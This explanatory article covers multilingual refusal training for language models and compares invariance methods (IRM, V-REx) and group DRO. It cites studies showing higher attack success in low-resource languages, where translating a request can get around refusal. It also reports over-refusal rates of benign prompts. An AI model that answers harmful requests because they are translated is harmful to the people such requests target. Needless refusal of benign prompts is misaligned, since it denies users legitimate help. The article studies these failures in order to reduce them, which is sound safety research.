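# Treating languages as training environments for learning invariant refusal behaviour

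## Refusal training and the problem of the unseen language

A large language model is a program that continues text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, it learns patterns from a very large body of writing. It learns dozens of languages this way, along with knowledge that could help someone commit fraud or build a weapon. Developers therefore add a later stage, safety training, to teach the model to decline harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. Safety training is mostly in English. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, reports that safety training rarely happens in other languages, and that where it does, it covers only a handful of high-resource ones.

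Users thus write to these models in many languages that safety training left out. These languages are unseen in safety training, though pretraining has usually covered them to some degree. Whether the model still refuses harmful requests in such a language is a question about generalization. Domain generalization is the area of machine learning that studies how to learn from several sources of data and perform well on a new one. Researchers in this area call each source an environment, so here each training language is an environment.

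### How developers train refusal

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests mainly through two methods. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), they pair each harmful prompt with an example refusal and each harmless prompt with an example of a helpful reply. They then train the model to imitate these examples by adjusting its parameters to make each token of the example answer more probable, given the prompt and the tokens before it.

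Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses two answers to the same prompt x, a better one t⁺ and a worse one t⁻. Training raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse, measured against a frozen copy of the model from before this step. For a model p and frozen copy q, the loss on one pair is

−log σ( β [ log p(t⁺|x)/q(t⁺|x) − log p(t⁻|x)/q(t⁻|x) ] )

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β governs how tightly training holds the model to its starting point. For a harmful prompt the better answer is a refusal. For a harmless one it is the helpful reply, and a needless refusal can serve as the worse.

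In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) applied supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to open models on a mixture of refusals, benign answers and general instructions, then applied DPO to pairs of answers sampled from the fine-tuned model. On Olmo-3-7B, SFT cut the share of harmful multilingual prompts that drew an unsafe answer from 21.5% to 4.3%, but refusals of harmless prompts rose from 2.7% to 28.4%. DPO then lowered the two rates to 2.9% and 19.8%. On the instruction-tuned Apertus-8B, both rates were lower after the full sequence than before it. Any claim about refusal needs both rates, because a model can always look safer by refusing more of everything.

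### How researchers measure refusal

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful prompts that the model answers unsafely. Over-refusal is the share of benign prompts that it refuses. Neuwinger and colleagues measured over-refusal with matched pairs of prompts, made by replacing only the harmful phrase in a request with a harmless one. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, had an ASR of only 0.4% on their translated harmful prompts but refused 31.8% of the benign counterparts. Some of those refusals may have been sensible, because human raters agreed with only 65% of the "benign" labels they checked.

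ASR and the refusal rate do not add up to 100%, because some replies neither refuse nor provide harmful content. *Lost in Translation?* (Shukla, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that answered a Kannada request for a phishing email with remarks about the silk and sandalwood of Karnataka. About half of all replies to the paper's harmful Hindi prompts fell into neither category. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026), however, counts every coherent reply that is not a refusal as a successful attack, so its rates are not directly comparable with those of studies that require harmful content.

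A low attack success rate may also mean that the model did not understand the request. *Exploring Adversarial Robustness and Safety Alignment in Multilingual Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that in several low-resource languages attacks seldom succeeded but the model also seldom refused, apparently because of incomprehension. How much this matters depends on the model. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) put incomprehension at 2.2% of responses from the Grok family, too little to alter their results.

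Sorting thousands of replies by hand in twenty languages is expensive, so most researchers use a judge model, a second language model given written criteria. Its labels usually agree well with people's. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, audited 600 low-resource replies and found that their judge matched the human label in 92.5% of cases. In 32 of the 45 disagreements, the judge labelled the reply a refusal and the human did not, which makes the models look somewhat safer than they are. The Frontier Model Forum, however, describes an exercise led by Singapore's AI Safety Institute in which automated judges differed materially from human experts in several languages, most of all in Japanese and Telugu.

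The prompts generally come from translation. The standard example is MultiJail, which Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) built from 315 harmful English prompts in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*. Native speakers translated each prompt into nine other languages: Chinese, Italian, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean, Thai, Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. Translation keeps the request the same while the language varies, which allows comparison between languages. However, a translated benchmark omits harms with no English counterpart, and a bad translation can be mistaken for a safety failure. Zhang and colleagues found that translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in how much harder particular prompts became in particular languages, although severe mistranslations accounted for some of the extreme cases.

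### High-resource and low-resource languages

"Resource" refers to the amount of digital text in a language, not the number of people who speak it. Developers seldom publish the make-up of their pretraining data, so researchers use Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, instead. Deng and colleagues class a language as high-resource if it supplies more than 1% of that archive, medium-resource between 0.1% and 1%, and low-resource below 0.1%. Bengali is low-resource under these thresholds, despite having about 285 million native speakers by their count. The labels vary between papers. Ifebi and colleagues use four tiers and place Swahili in the same one as Hindi, while the Common Crawl thresholds separate them.

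In 2023, Deng and colleagues were among the first to document the gap, finding that ChatGPT and GPT-4 produced unsafe content about three times as often in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones. More recently, Shukla and colleagues compared their results for five Indic languages with results for European languages from Derner and Batistič's *Beyond Words* (2025). The table adds each study's English baseline.

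| Language | Refusal rate (%) | Attack success rate (%) | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 82.7 | 4.7 | Derner and Batistič |
| Spanish | 86.3 | 1.3 | Derner and Batistič |
| French | 83.0 | 4.0 | Derner and Batistič |
| German | 80.7 | 3.7 | Derner and Batistič |
| English | 39.3 | 4.7 | Shukla and colleagues |
| Hindi | 43.8 | 6.1 | Shukla and colleagues |
| Marathi | 40.7 | 10.4 | Shukla and colleagues |
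| Assamese | 29.9 | 10.2 | Shukla and colleagues |
| Gujarati | 22.0 | 22.0 | Shukla and colleagues |
| Kannada | 21.4 | 21.1 | Shukla and colleagues |

Much of the drop in refusal, from above 80% in the European languages to between 21% and 44% in the Indian ones, has nothing to do with language. Derner and Batistič tested GPT-4.1-mini, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen2-VL-72B, with GPT-4o as judge. (The three French attack rates they plot, 1%, 4% and 1%, average 2.0%, not 4.0%.) Shukla and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-20B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-32B, with Llama-3.3-70B as judge, and drew half their prompts from a second benchmark. Their models refused only 39.3% of the harmful prompts in English, less than in Hindi or Marathi. Comparing languages within the Indic study is sounder because the models are the same. Going from English to Gujarati or Kannada roughly halved refusal and multiplied attack success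 by four or five.

Aziz and colleagues supply the control that this comparison lacks by giving the same translated prompts to the same three models, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, in 23 languages. The models refused an average of 87.9% of harmful prompts in high-resource languages, 78.9% in medium-resource languages and 43.9% in low-resource languages. Averaging the paper's figures over the three models gives 90% for French, 89% for Spanish and 88% for German, against 75% for Hindi and 50% for Sinhala. A European–Indic gap therefore remains when models, prompts and judge are the same, though for Hindi it is far smaller than the table suggests. Refusal of harmless prompts stayed near 10% in the low-resource group, so the models were not simply failing at everything. Resource level does not fully predict refusal, however. Llama refused 57% of harmful prompts in Japanese, a high-resource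 language, and 77% in Hebrew, a medium-resource one.

In the newest evidence, safety does not weaken in low-resource languages for every model, although the review *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes the weakening as a consistent finding. Zhang and colleagues ran MultiJail on 61 configurations of commercial models, each pairing a model with particular sampling settings, and 22 were least safe in English, including all 16 Grok and all four DeepSeek configurations. Neuwinger and colleagues found the same split in open models. Translation raised attack success on Olmo-3.1-32B from zero to 13.7%, lowered it on Llama-3.3-70B from 13.0% to 5.3%, and barely changed it on Qwen3.5-27B, where it stayed under 1%. An account of how refusal carries over between languages has to explain why it does so in some models and not in others.

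### The question in exact form

A request has an intent z, which is what the user wants. Expressing that intent in language l gives a prompt x = g(z, l), so the same z produces different strings in French and Hindi. The correct action y is either to refuse or to answer. In the simplest case, y depends only on z. For example, a model should refuse a request for a nerve agent in any language. But local law and custom can change the correct action, and then y also depends on l.

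An environment is the distribution of prompts and target responses belonging to one language. Write f(x) for the action the model takes on prompt x. The risk in language l is the model's average error there:

R(l) = average, over the requests made in language l, of loss( f(g(z, l)), y )

If the loss is 1 for a wrong action and 0 for a right one, and we leave aside replies that neither refuse nor answer, R(l) equals h times the attack success rate plus (1 − h) times the over-refusal rate, where h is the share of requests that are harmful.

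Pooled training, or empirical risk minimization (ERM), mixes the examples from all training languages and minimizes the average loss. This amounts to minimizing the sum of w(l)R(l) over the training languages, where w(l) is the share of examples in language l and R(l) is the risk in that language. If nine examples in ten are English, English receives nine tenths of the weight. The sum does not include the unseen-language risk R(u), where u is a language outside the training set.

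The question is then: given that R(l) is low for every training language l, what further conditions make R(u) low?

Zero training risk does not guarantee correct behaviour in an unseen language, so some further condition is necessary. Suppose that safety training covers English, French and Hindi, and that the model learns to refuse harmful requests in those three languages and to answer everything else. Its training risk is zero, but it answers every harmful request in Sinhala, and no amount of extra English, French or Hindi data would expose the fault. A model that refuses everything in unfamiliar languages would fit the same data equally well, but in Sinhala its attack success rate would be zero and its over-refusal rate 100%. Real models tend to do better than either. Neuwinger and colleagues report that gains in languages left out of training were close to those in the trained languages,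 so something must be steering training away from these bad solutions.

### Four views of what makes refusal carry over

On the invariance view, training should make refusal depend only on features whose relation to the correct action is the same in every language, using objectives such as invariant risk minimization (IRM) or risk extrapolation (V-REx). On the worst-language view, training should concentrate on whichever language currently has the highest loss, as group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) does, so that no language is neglected. On the pooled-training view, minimizing average loss over sufficiently varied data works as well as either special objective. On the shared-meaning view, the credit belongs to pretraining, which may already have given the same intent similar internal representations in different languages. This fits *The Language Barrier* (2024), in which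 Shen, Tan and colleagues found that safety training in lower-resource languages brought little improvement and concluded that the bottleneck lies in pretraining.

The first three views come from a theory developed largely for classifiers, which return one label from a fixed list. A language model returns text, so three parts of the theory need adapting.

IRM needs the most adaptation. It seeks an internal representation on which the same classifier is optimal in every environment. But a language model's final layer determines the next token, and the token that begins a good refusal in Hindi is wrong in French. The representation must therefore encode the language, even if the decision to refuse should not depend on it. A sensible adaptation would apply the condition only to the decision to refuse or answer, not to the wording.

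V-REx and group DRO need only one loss per environment, so their formulas carry over unchanged, but a language's loss reflects more than whether the model refuses. The SFT loss rises as the target tokens become less probable, which also depends on how fluently the model writes the language and how its vocabulary splits the words. Amharic could have the highest loss because the model spells it badly, even if it refuses reliably, and group DRO would then mainly train the model to spell Amharic better. DPO has a similar problem because its loss measures change from a frozen model, which may be safer in some languages than in others.

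Finally, the theory usually assumes that the learner has no data from the new environment. But pretraining typically includes some text in language u, perhaps a great deal, and the model lacks only refusal training in that language. Guarantees that assume no data may therefore be too pessimistic here. They also leave out the pretraining text, which is the main resource the shared-meaning view relies on.

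## The view that refusal should be learned as what stays constant across languages

The reason to refuse to help with a phishing email is the same in French, Hindi and Sinhala, but the script, grammar and level of politeness change. On the invariance view, a developer with safety data in several languages can use this contrast to separate the reason from the wording.

*Semantic Fibers and Cross-Gram Interference* (2026) defines the goal precisely. It groups prompts by intent before anyone inspects the model, and gives each prompt a score that is positive when the model refuses. A multilingual jailbreak is a change of sign within one group, such as when the model refuses a request in English but answers its translation.

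### The causal origin of the idea

The idea comes from statistics, where it began as a way to tell causes from correlates. In *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) observe that a model built on the causes of an outcome generally keeps working when circumstances change, while other models may predict very poorly. Using this, they take data from several settings and collect every model that predicts equally well in all of them. The causal model will be in that collection with high probability.

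Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, give a small example in which X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂:

X₁ = noise with variance s

Y = X₁ + noise with variance s

X₂ = Y + noise with variance 1

The variance s differs between environments. The best linear prediction of Y from both variables gives X₂ a weight of s/(s + 1), which is 0.91 when s is 10 and 0.95 when s is 20. The best prediction from X₁ alone is X₁, whatever the value of s. In training, X₂ predicts Y much better than X₁ does because it is a close copy of Y. But if something other than Y later determines X₂, a rule that relies on X₂ can be wrong by any amount, while the rule based on X₁ works as before. The only sign of this risk in the training data is the small change in weight from 0.91 to 0.95, and pooling the two environments before training removes it.

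For refusal, the stable mechanism is the policy that determines which intents to refuse. A prompt's wording also depends on the language and on who collected the prompts, so the relation between wording and the correct action can change. Suppose a developer took the harmful Hindi prompts from online forums and the harmless ones from customer-service logs. Slang would then predict harm in Hindi, perhaps less so in French, and not at all in Sinhala. On the invariance view, the difference between Hindi and French is evidence that slang is not the reason to refuse.

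### Invariant risk minimization

The method of Peters and colleagues selects among variables that somebody has already defined. Raw text has no ready-made variable for intent, just as the pixels of a photograph have none for "cow". Arjovsky and colleagues therefore learn the features as well. They split the predictor into a representation Φ, which turns the input into features, and a classifier w, which turns the features into an answer. Writing Rₗ for the risk in language l, invariant risk minimization (IRM) is the problem

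minimize over Φ and w: the sum of Rₗ(w∘Φ) over the training languages

subject to: w minimizes Rₗ(w∘Φ) in each training language l

where w∘Φ means applying Φ and then w. The problem has two levels because each condition contains a minimization of its own. The outer level asks for low total loss. The inner level requires w to be the best classifier for these features in each language taken separately. If the French data alone would call for a different w from the Hindi data, then Φ fails the condition, however low its total loss.

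For squared loss and for cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers and language models, the condition requires the average correct answer among inputs with a given feature value to be the same in every environment where that value occurs. For example, if 90% of French inputs with a certain feature value are harmful, then 90% of Hindi inputs with that value must be harmful too.

The strongest theoretical support comes from *Out-of-Distribution Optimality of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Toyota and Fukumizu, 2023), which proves that, under certain conditions, a solution to the two-level problem also has the lowest possible worst-case risk across all environments, including those absent from training. The proof does not require the data to follow a linear model, but it does assume that whatever is invariant across the training environments is invariant across all environments, that the training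 data cover the full range of the stable features, and that Φ has enough dimensions to hold those features. It also assumes that the problem can be solved exactly, which is difficult.

Arjovsky and colleagues therefore offer a practical version, IRMv1, which replaces the conditions with a penalty:

minimize over Φ: the sum over l of [ Rₗ(Φ) + λ · ( dRₗ(w·Φ)/dw at w = 1 )² ]

Here Φ produces the final score, and w is reduced to a single number, fixed at 1. The first term, Rₗ(Φ), is the ordinary loss in language l. When λ = 0, only this term remains, and IRMv1 becomes pooled training with equal weight for each language.

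The derivative in the second term measures how the loss in language l would change if one multiplied every score by slightly more than 1. A negative value means that larger scores would fit that language better, so the model is too cautious there. A positive value means that the scores are already too large. Squaring makes both count as violations, and λ sets how much extra loss training will accept to remove them. The penalty is zero only if no rescaling would help in any training language. (A model that always outputs zero also meets this test, but the loss term rules it out.)

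Fixing w at a single number makes the problem tractable but weakens the condition. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) shows simple cases where IRMv1 selects a worse predictor than pooled training. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) describes further limits.

### Risk extrapolation

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) proposes a simpler penalty, V-REx:

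minimize: the sum of Rₗ over the training languages + λ · (variance of Rₗ across the training languages)

A model that relies on slang will have a lower loss in the language where slang is the better guide. The variance term penalizes this unevenness. Training can reduce the variance by lowering the loss in the worst language or by raising it in the best one. According to the paper, raising it is sometimes necessary because a low loss in one language may come from a cue that fails in others.

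Risk extrapolation is named for the new environments it prepares a model for. A mixture of French and Hindi data has a loss between the French and Hindi losses, and risk extrapolation also considers environments that exaggerate the difference between the two. If the loss is the same in French and Hindi, it is the same in all of these mixed and exaggerated environments. *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) tries to bring invariance penalties into safety training.

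### Colored MNIST

The standard demonstration of IRM is Colored MNIST, which Arjovsky and colleagues made from MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The task is to classify each digit as 0–4 or 5–9. They flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so a digit's shape agrees with its label 75% of the time. They then coloured each digit red or green so that colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, which makes it a better predictor than shape in both. In the test environment, colour agrees with the label only 10% of the time.

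| Method | Training accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 87.4 | 17.1 |
| IRMv1 | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| V-REx | 71.5 | 68.7 |
| Pooled training on grey images | 73.5 | 73.0 |
| Best possible use of shape alone | 75 | 75 |

IRMv1 lost about 17 points of training accuracy and gained about 50 in the test environment. It came within about six points of a network that never saw colour, even though colour was not identified as the misleading feature during training. The reliability of colour differed by only ten points between the two training environments, but that was enough for the model to handle a complete reversal. The main attraction for refusal is that the method doesn't need the misleading features to be specified, because a developer cannot list in advance every accident of wording in a multilingual dataset.

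However, Colored MNIST is a favourable case because it has three properties that languages aren't guaranteed to have. Colour is its only misleading feature, shape is equally reliable in all three environments, and a network can recognize a 7 by the same steps whatever its colour.

### Matching the answers rather than the features

IRM and V-REx aim to learn features for which P(Y|Φ(X)), the probability of each answer given the features, is the same in every environment. P(Φ(X)), the distribution of the features themselves, can still vary. Another family of methods requires P(Φ(X)) to be the same too, training the representation until data from different environments look alike. This is the wrong constraint for languages because P(Y|Φ(X)) is what should stay constant, although the approach can seem natural because it amounts to removing the language from the representation.

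Requiring features to have the same distribution in every language limits accuracy when the share of harmful requests differs, as an example from Arjovsky and colleagues shows. Suppose that half of the requests are harmful in French and 90% in Hindi. If the features have the same distribution in both languages, a model that refuses half of the French requests must also refuse half of the Hindi ones. It can then be right on at most 60% of the Hindi requests, by refusing 50% that are harmful and answering the 10% that are harmless. (The paper gives a ceiling of 20%, which appears to be a mistake.) Requiring the same P(Y|Φ(X)), the probability that a request should be refused given its features, imposes no such limit. A feature that marks requests for weapons can be common in one language and rare in another, as long as requests with that feature should be refused in both.

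A developer could instead match the features separately within the harmful and the harmless requests. This removes the problem of unequal proportions, but it fails if the requests differ in kind. If the harmful French prompts are mostly about drugs and the harmful Hindi prompts mostly about fraud, good features ought to differ between the two sets, and matching would reduce that difference. *On Learning Language-Invariant Representations for Universal Machine Translation* (2020) proves a related result, that translation systems which align sentences from different languages in one shared space face a lower bound on their error, even with infinite data and unlimited computing power.

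### A refusal example with two training languages

The arithmetic of these methods is easiest to follow in a case small enough to work by hand. Kamath and colleagues use nearly the same arrangement as a simplified Colored MNIST. Take two training languages, A and B, and an unseen language C, with harmful and harmless prompts equally common in each. The model can read two features of a prompt:

- The harm feature is an imperfect reading of the intent. It agrees with the correct action 80% of the time in every language.
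- The wording cue is something like a blunt command in place of a polite question. Because of how people collected the prompts, it agrees with the correct action 90% of the time in A, 80% in B and 10% in C.

Assume also that, among prompts with the same correct action, the two features vary independently. Over equal amounts of data from A and B, the cue is right 85% of the time and the harm feature 80%. When the two disagree, the cue is more likely to be right, so pooled training produces a classifier that follows the cue. That classifier is right 85% of the time in training but 10% of the time in C. A classifier that follows the harm feature is right 80% of the time everywhere.

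To apply IRMv1, let Y be +1 when the model should refuse and −1 when it should answer, and let each feature take the same two values. The predictor is a × F, where F is one of the features and a is a multiplier. With squared loss, its risk in a language is 1 − 2am + a², where m is the average of F × Y in that language. A feature that is right 90% of the time has m = 0.8, one right 80% of the time has m = 0.6, and one right 10% of the time has m = −0.8. Training loss is lowest at a = 0.7 for the cue and a = 0.6 for the harm feature. The IRMv1 derivative is 2a(a − m).

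| | 0.7 × cue | 0.6 × harm feature |
|---|---|---|
| Loss in A | 0.37 | 0.64 |
| Loss in B | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Loss in C (unseen) | 2.61 | 0.64 |
| IRMv1 derivative in A | −0.14 | 0 |
| IRMv1 derivative in B | +0.14 | 0 |

A score of ±0.7 is too small in magnitude for language A, where the cue is more reliable than average, and too large for language B. The harm feature warrants the same confidence in both languages, so its derivatives are zero.

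The penalty still has to outweigh the difference in training loss. The cue's total loss over A and B is 1.02, against 1.28 for the harm feature, and the cue's squared derivatives add up to 0.0392. The harm feature is therefore selected only when 1.02 + 0.0392λ exceeds 1.28, so λ must be above 6.6. If the multiplier on the cue can adjust to the penalty, the threshold rises to 6.8. With λ at 1 or 5, IRMv1 would still select the cue and be wrong nine times in ten in C.

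A real model could also mix the two features. The best mixture for pooled training is 0.37 × harm feature + 0.54 × cue, which follows the cue whenever the two disagree. The harm feature gets the larger coefficient once λ passes about 12. But the developer has to choose λ without any data from C, and the average training loss gives no reason to choose a large value, since it only gets worse as λ grows.

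V-REx leads to the same choice by penalising variance in the losses. The cue's losses of 0.37 and 0.65 have a variance of 0.0196, while the harm feature's losses have zero variance, so the harm feature has the lower V-REx objective of the two once λ exceeds about 13. The example also illustrates extrapolation. The cue's reliability falls by ten points from A to B and by another seventy from B to C. Because the loss changes linearly with reliability, the cue's loss in C is 8 × 0.65 − 7 × 0.37 = 2.61, as in the table. If its losses in A and B had been equal, its loss in C would have been the same.

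All this holds only if the harm feature sometimes fails to predict the correct action. If it never failed, the cue would not help in pooled training.

### The English–Farsi experiment

No published study appears to have trained refusal with IRM across languages. The closest precedent is *Invariant Language Modeling* (Peyrard, Ghotra and colleagues, 2021), which treated English and Farsi as two environments in an experiment on general language modelling.

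Instead of the gradient penalty, Peyrard and colleagues used a method adapted from *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2020), which gives each environment its own classifier on top of shared features. The model predicts with the average of all the classifiers. Training takes the environments in turn, each time adjusting only that environment's classifier to lower the loss of the averaged prediction on that environment's data. Training is at a Nash equilibrium when no classifier can lower its own environment's loss by changing alone. Ahuja and colleagues prove that the averaged predictors at these equilibria are exactly the invariant predictors of IRM, provided that the set of allowed classifiers includes all sums and multiples of its members. Peyrard and colleagues use the body of the language model as Φ, which they update on every turn, and give each environment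 its own output layer.

English and Farsi share almost no vocabulary, so a method that keeps only what is common to both might keep nothing. To test this, Peyrard and colleagues trained XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual model that fills in missing words, for 5,000 steps on 10,000 Wikipedia articles in each language. Its perplexity on unseen English and Farsi documents fell from 14.56 to 6.44. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing among, so lower is better.

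The training clearly did not destroy what the model knew, but the result is weak evidence about invariance. The comparison is with the model before any further training, and ordinary pooled training on Wikipedia would probably have lowered perplexity too. In the same paper's experiment on English articles, some cluttered with HTML code, pooled training lowered the perplexity of the small model DistilBERT from 14.43 to 4.71, compared with 4.43 for the invariant method, so most of the improvement came from further training of any kind. The English–Farsi experiment also had no third language, so it did not test carry-over. The paper's evidence on unseen environments concerns kinds of text, such as emails and medical abstracts. On unseen kinds, DistilBERT's perplexity was modestly lower with the invariant method than with pooled training (30.3 versus 31.5).

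Peyrard and colleagues suggest a less favourable explanation for the large drop, which is that the model may have learned to recognize the two languages and treat them separately. *Out-of-distribution Prediction with Invariant Risk Minimization* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) had already described this problem. IRM compares environments only where their feature values overlap, so if the features reveal the environment, there is nothing to compare. Guo and colleagues built a version of Colored MNIST in which 90% of the images in one training environment belonged to one class, against 10% in the other, so that recognizing the environment was nearly enough to predict the class. IRM's test accuracy fell sharply when the misleading correlations were strong.

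Language models are especially prone to this problem because their features have to encode the language anyway. In the worked example, a model whose features encode the language can use 0.8 × cue in A and 0.6 × cue in B. Both IRMv1 derivatives are then zero and the total loss is 1.00, below the harm feature's 1.28. No value of λ would give the harm feature a lower IRMv1 objective than this predictor. Harmful and harmless prompts are already equally common in both languages in this example, so balancing the data does not fix the problem.

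V-REx would penalize the same predictor because its losses differ (0.36 and 0.64). But a language-aware model can also satisfy V-REx. If it uses both features in B and a deliberately weakened cue in A, its loss is 0.47 in each, again lower than with the harm feature alone.

As a remedy, Guo and colleagues propose adding a second penalty that makes the features of each class overlap across environments. This brings back the drawback of matching when the kinds of harmful request differ between languages. Translating every prompt into every training language would avoid that drawback by making the requests the same, but translation creates another problem.

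### What the invariance view has to assume

Invariance can explain or improve refusal in an unseen language only if three conditions hold. The rule linking intent to the correct action must be the same in every language, misleading cues must vary between the training languages, and the model must be able to compute the stable features in the new language.

The rule for when to refuse changes between languages where law and custom call for different answers, as they may with alcohol, gambling or political speech. If a developer wants the model to refuse a topic in one language and discuss it in another, the topic is no longer an invariant feature, and an invariance penalty would push the model to ignore it.

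The method can detect a cue only when the cue's reliability varies between the training languages, and translated data may remove that variation. If a developer translates one English safety dataset in which most harmful prompts are blunt commands, a faithful translation keeps them blunt in every language. Bluntness might then agree with the correct action 85% of the time in both A and B. Its IRMv1 derivatives would be zero, its losses would be equal in the two languages, and its total loss would be lower than the harm feature's, so both IRMv1 and V-REx would select it. Arjovsky and colleagues make a similar point about random subsets of a single dataset, which follow the same distribution and so provide no variation to learn from.

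The number of languages also matters. For linear models, Arjovsky and colleagues prove that invariance across the training environments extends to all environments if the number of training environments exceeds d − r + d/r, where d is the number of input dimensions and r is the number that the representation keeps. The environments must also differ in sufficiently independent ways. If the representation drops ten misleading dimensions out of 1,000, it takes 12 languages to exceed this threshold. They could not prove a matching result for nonlinear models, although two environments were enough on Colored MNIST.

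*Learning from Mistakes* (2026) applies the same idea to language models. It treats different types of faulty reasoning as environments and uses IRM to explain why training on many types of error helps a model more than training on one.

The hardest requirement to meet through the choice of objective is that the model can compute the relevant features in the new language. The linear theorem assumes that a single fixed operation recovers the stable variable from the input in every environment. This is reasonable for digits in two colours, but a Sinhala prompt may share almost no tokens with its French translation. Neither penalty teaches the model to read Sinhala, so that ability has to come from pretraining.

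Differences in how well the model detects intent can cause problems even among the training languages. Suppose it detects intent well in A and poorly in B, so that the harm feature agrees with the correct action 90% of the time in A and 70% in B. The average is still 80%, but 0.6 × harm feature now has IRMv1 derivatives of −0.24 and +0.24, larger in magnitude than the cue's. Its losses, 0.40 and 0.88, are also further apart than the cue's 0.37 and 0.65. The cue also has the lower total loss, so it beats the harm feature under both methods at every value of λ. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* acknowledges part of this problem. V-REx does not distinguish an environment that the model has learned badly from one that is inherently noisy, and it can force equally bad predictions in every environment.

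## The view that training should protect the worst-served language

Uneven refusal is a problem whatever its cause, because people who write in the weakest language get the least protection. Pooled training does little to correct this. Suppose that 95% of requests are in English, where the model takes the wrong action 2% of the time, and 5% are in Sinhala, where it does so 40% of the time. The average error rate is only 3.9%. Cutting the English rate from 2% to 1% would lower this average by as much as cutting the Sinhala rate from 40% to 21%.

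Supporters of worst-language weighting object to this partly because they consider it unfair. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, observe that a model can be highly accurate on average and still fail consistently on rare groups. Supporters also object on security grounds, because anyone with translation software can write in Sinhala. An attacker can therefore choose the language in which the model refuses least often, so the model's safety against that attacker depends on how well it refuses in that language.

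### The objective and the algorithm

Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) minimizes the highest loss instead of the average:

minimize over θ: the largest Rₗ(θ) among the training languages

where θ stands for the model's parameters. The same problem can be written with a weight qₗ for each language:

minimize over θ: the maximum over q of the sum of qₗRₗ(θ)

where the weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1. The two forms are equivalent because the sum is largest when all the weight is on the language with the highest loss. The second form is more practical because the weights can change gradually during training. The algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues starts with equal weights and repeats four steps:

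1. Pick a training language at random and draw an example, or a small batch, from its data.
2. Compute the loss and multiply that language's weight by exp(η × loss), where η is a step size.
3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Adjust the model's parameters to lower the loss on the example, scaling the adjustment by the language's weight.

For example, suppose that three languages have equal weights and losses of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, that the step size is 1, and that all three weights change together. The multipliers are 1.11, 1.22 and 2.46, and dividing by the sum gives weights of about 0.23, 0.26 and 0.51. The weakest language's share of the total weight has risen from a third to about half. If the losses never changed, it would reach 95% after five updates. Practical step sizes are much smaller, so the weights change more slowly.

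The procedure adds less than 5% to the running time of ordinary training. For convex losses, which have no local minima other than the global one, Sagawa and colleagues prove an upper bound on the gap between the worst-group loss and its best possible value. The bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√T after T steps and grows roughly in proportion to the number of groups. Soma, Gatmiry and Jegelka (2022), in *Optimal algorithms for group distributionally robust optimization and beyond*, reduce this growth to at most the square root of the number of groups and prove that no algorithm can do better by more than a constant factor. Going from 5 languages to 20 would take at most about 4 times as many steps to guarantee the same gap, compared with about 16 under the older bound. Neither bound applies to a language model, because the losses of neural networks are not convex.

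### Why large networks need strong regularization

Sagawa and colleagues found that group DRO often doesn't help a large network under standard training settings. They tested it on three datasets with a known misleading cue. In Waterbirds, the background usually matches the type of bird, and only 56 of 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. In CelebA, the task is to recognize blond hair, and few of the blond people are men. In MultiNLI, the task is to judge whether one sentence contradicts another, and words such as "never" usually go with contradiction. Each combination of cue and correct answer formed a group. The table gives the accuracy on new examples from the worst group.

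| Dataset | Training settings | Pooled training (%) | Group DRO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Standard | 60.0 | 76.9 |
| Waterbirds | Strong penalty on large parameters | 21.3 | 84.6 |
| CelebA | Standard | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| CelebA | Strong penalty on large parameters | 37.8 | 86.7 |
| MultiNLI | Standard | 65.7 | 66.4 |
| MultiNLI | Early stopping | 66.0 | 77.7 |

Under standard settings, the networks fit almost every training example, including the rare ones. If the loss is zero on every example, then the average loss and the worst-group loss are both zero, so the same network is optimal for both objectives. Its failures appear only on new examples, which do not affect the weights. (This does not explain everything, since group DRO improved Waterbirds by 17 points even under standard settings.)

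Regularization limits how closely a network can fit its training data, either by penalizing large parameters or by stopping training early. The network must then get some training examples wrong, and the training objective determines which ones. On Waterbirds with the strong penalty, the network got only 35.7% of the worst group's training images right under pooled training, compared with 97.5% under group DRO.

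A large language model could likewise memorize a few thousand refusals in every training language, leaving group DRO nothing to correct. Early stopping looks like the better remedy, because stronger parameter penalties did not help on MultiNLI, the only language task of the three. A correction for small groups may also help. Sagawa and colleagues add C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the number of examples in the group and C is a constant. With C = 1, this would add 0.10 to the loss for a language with 100 examples and 0.01 for a language with 10,000. On Waterbirds, the correction raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

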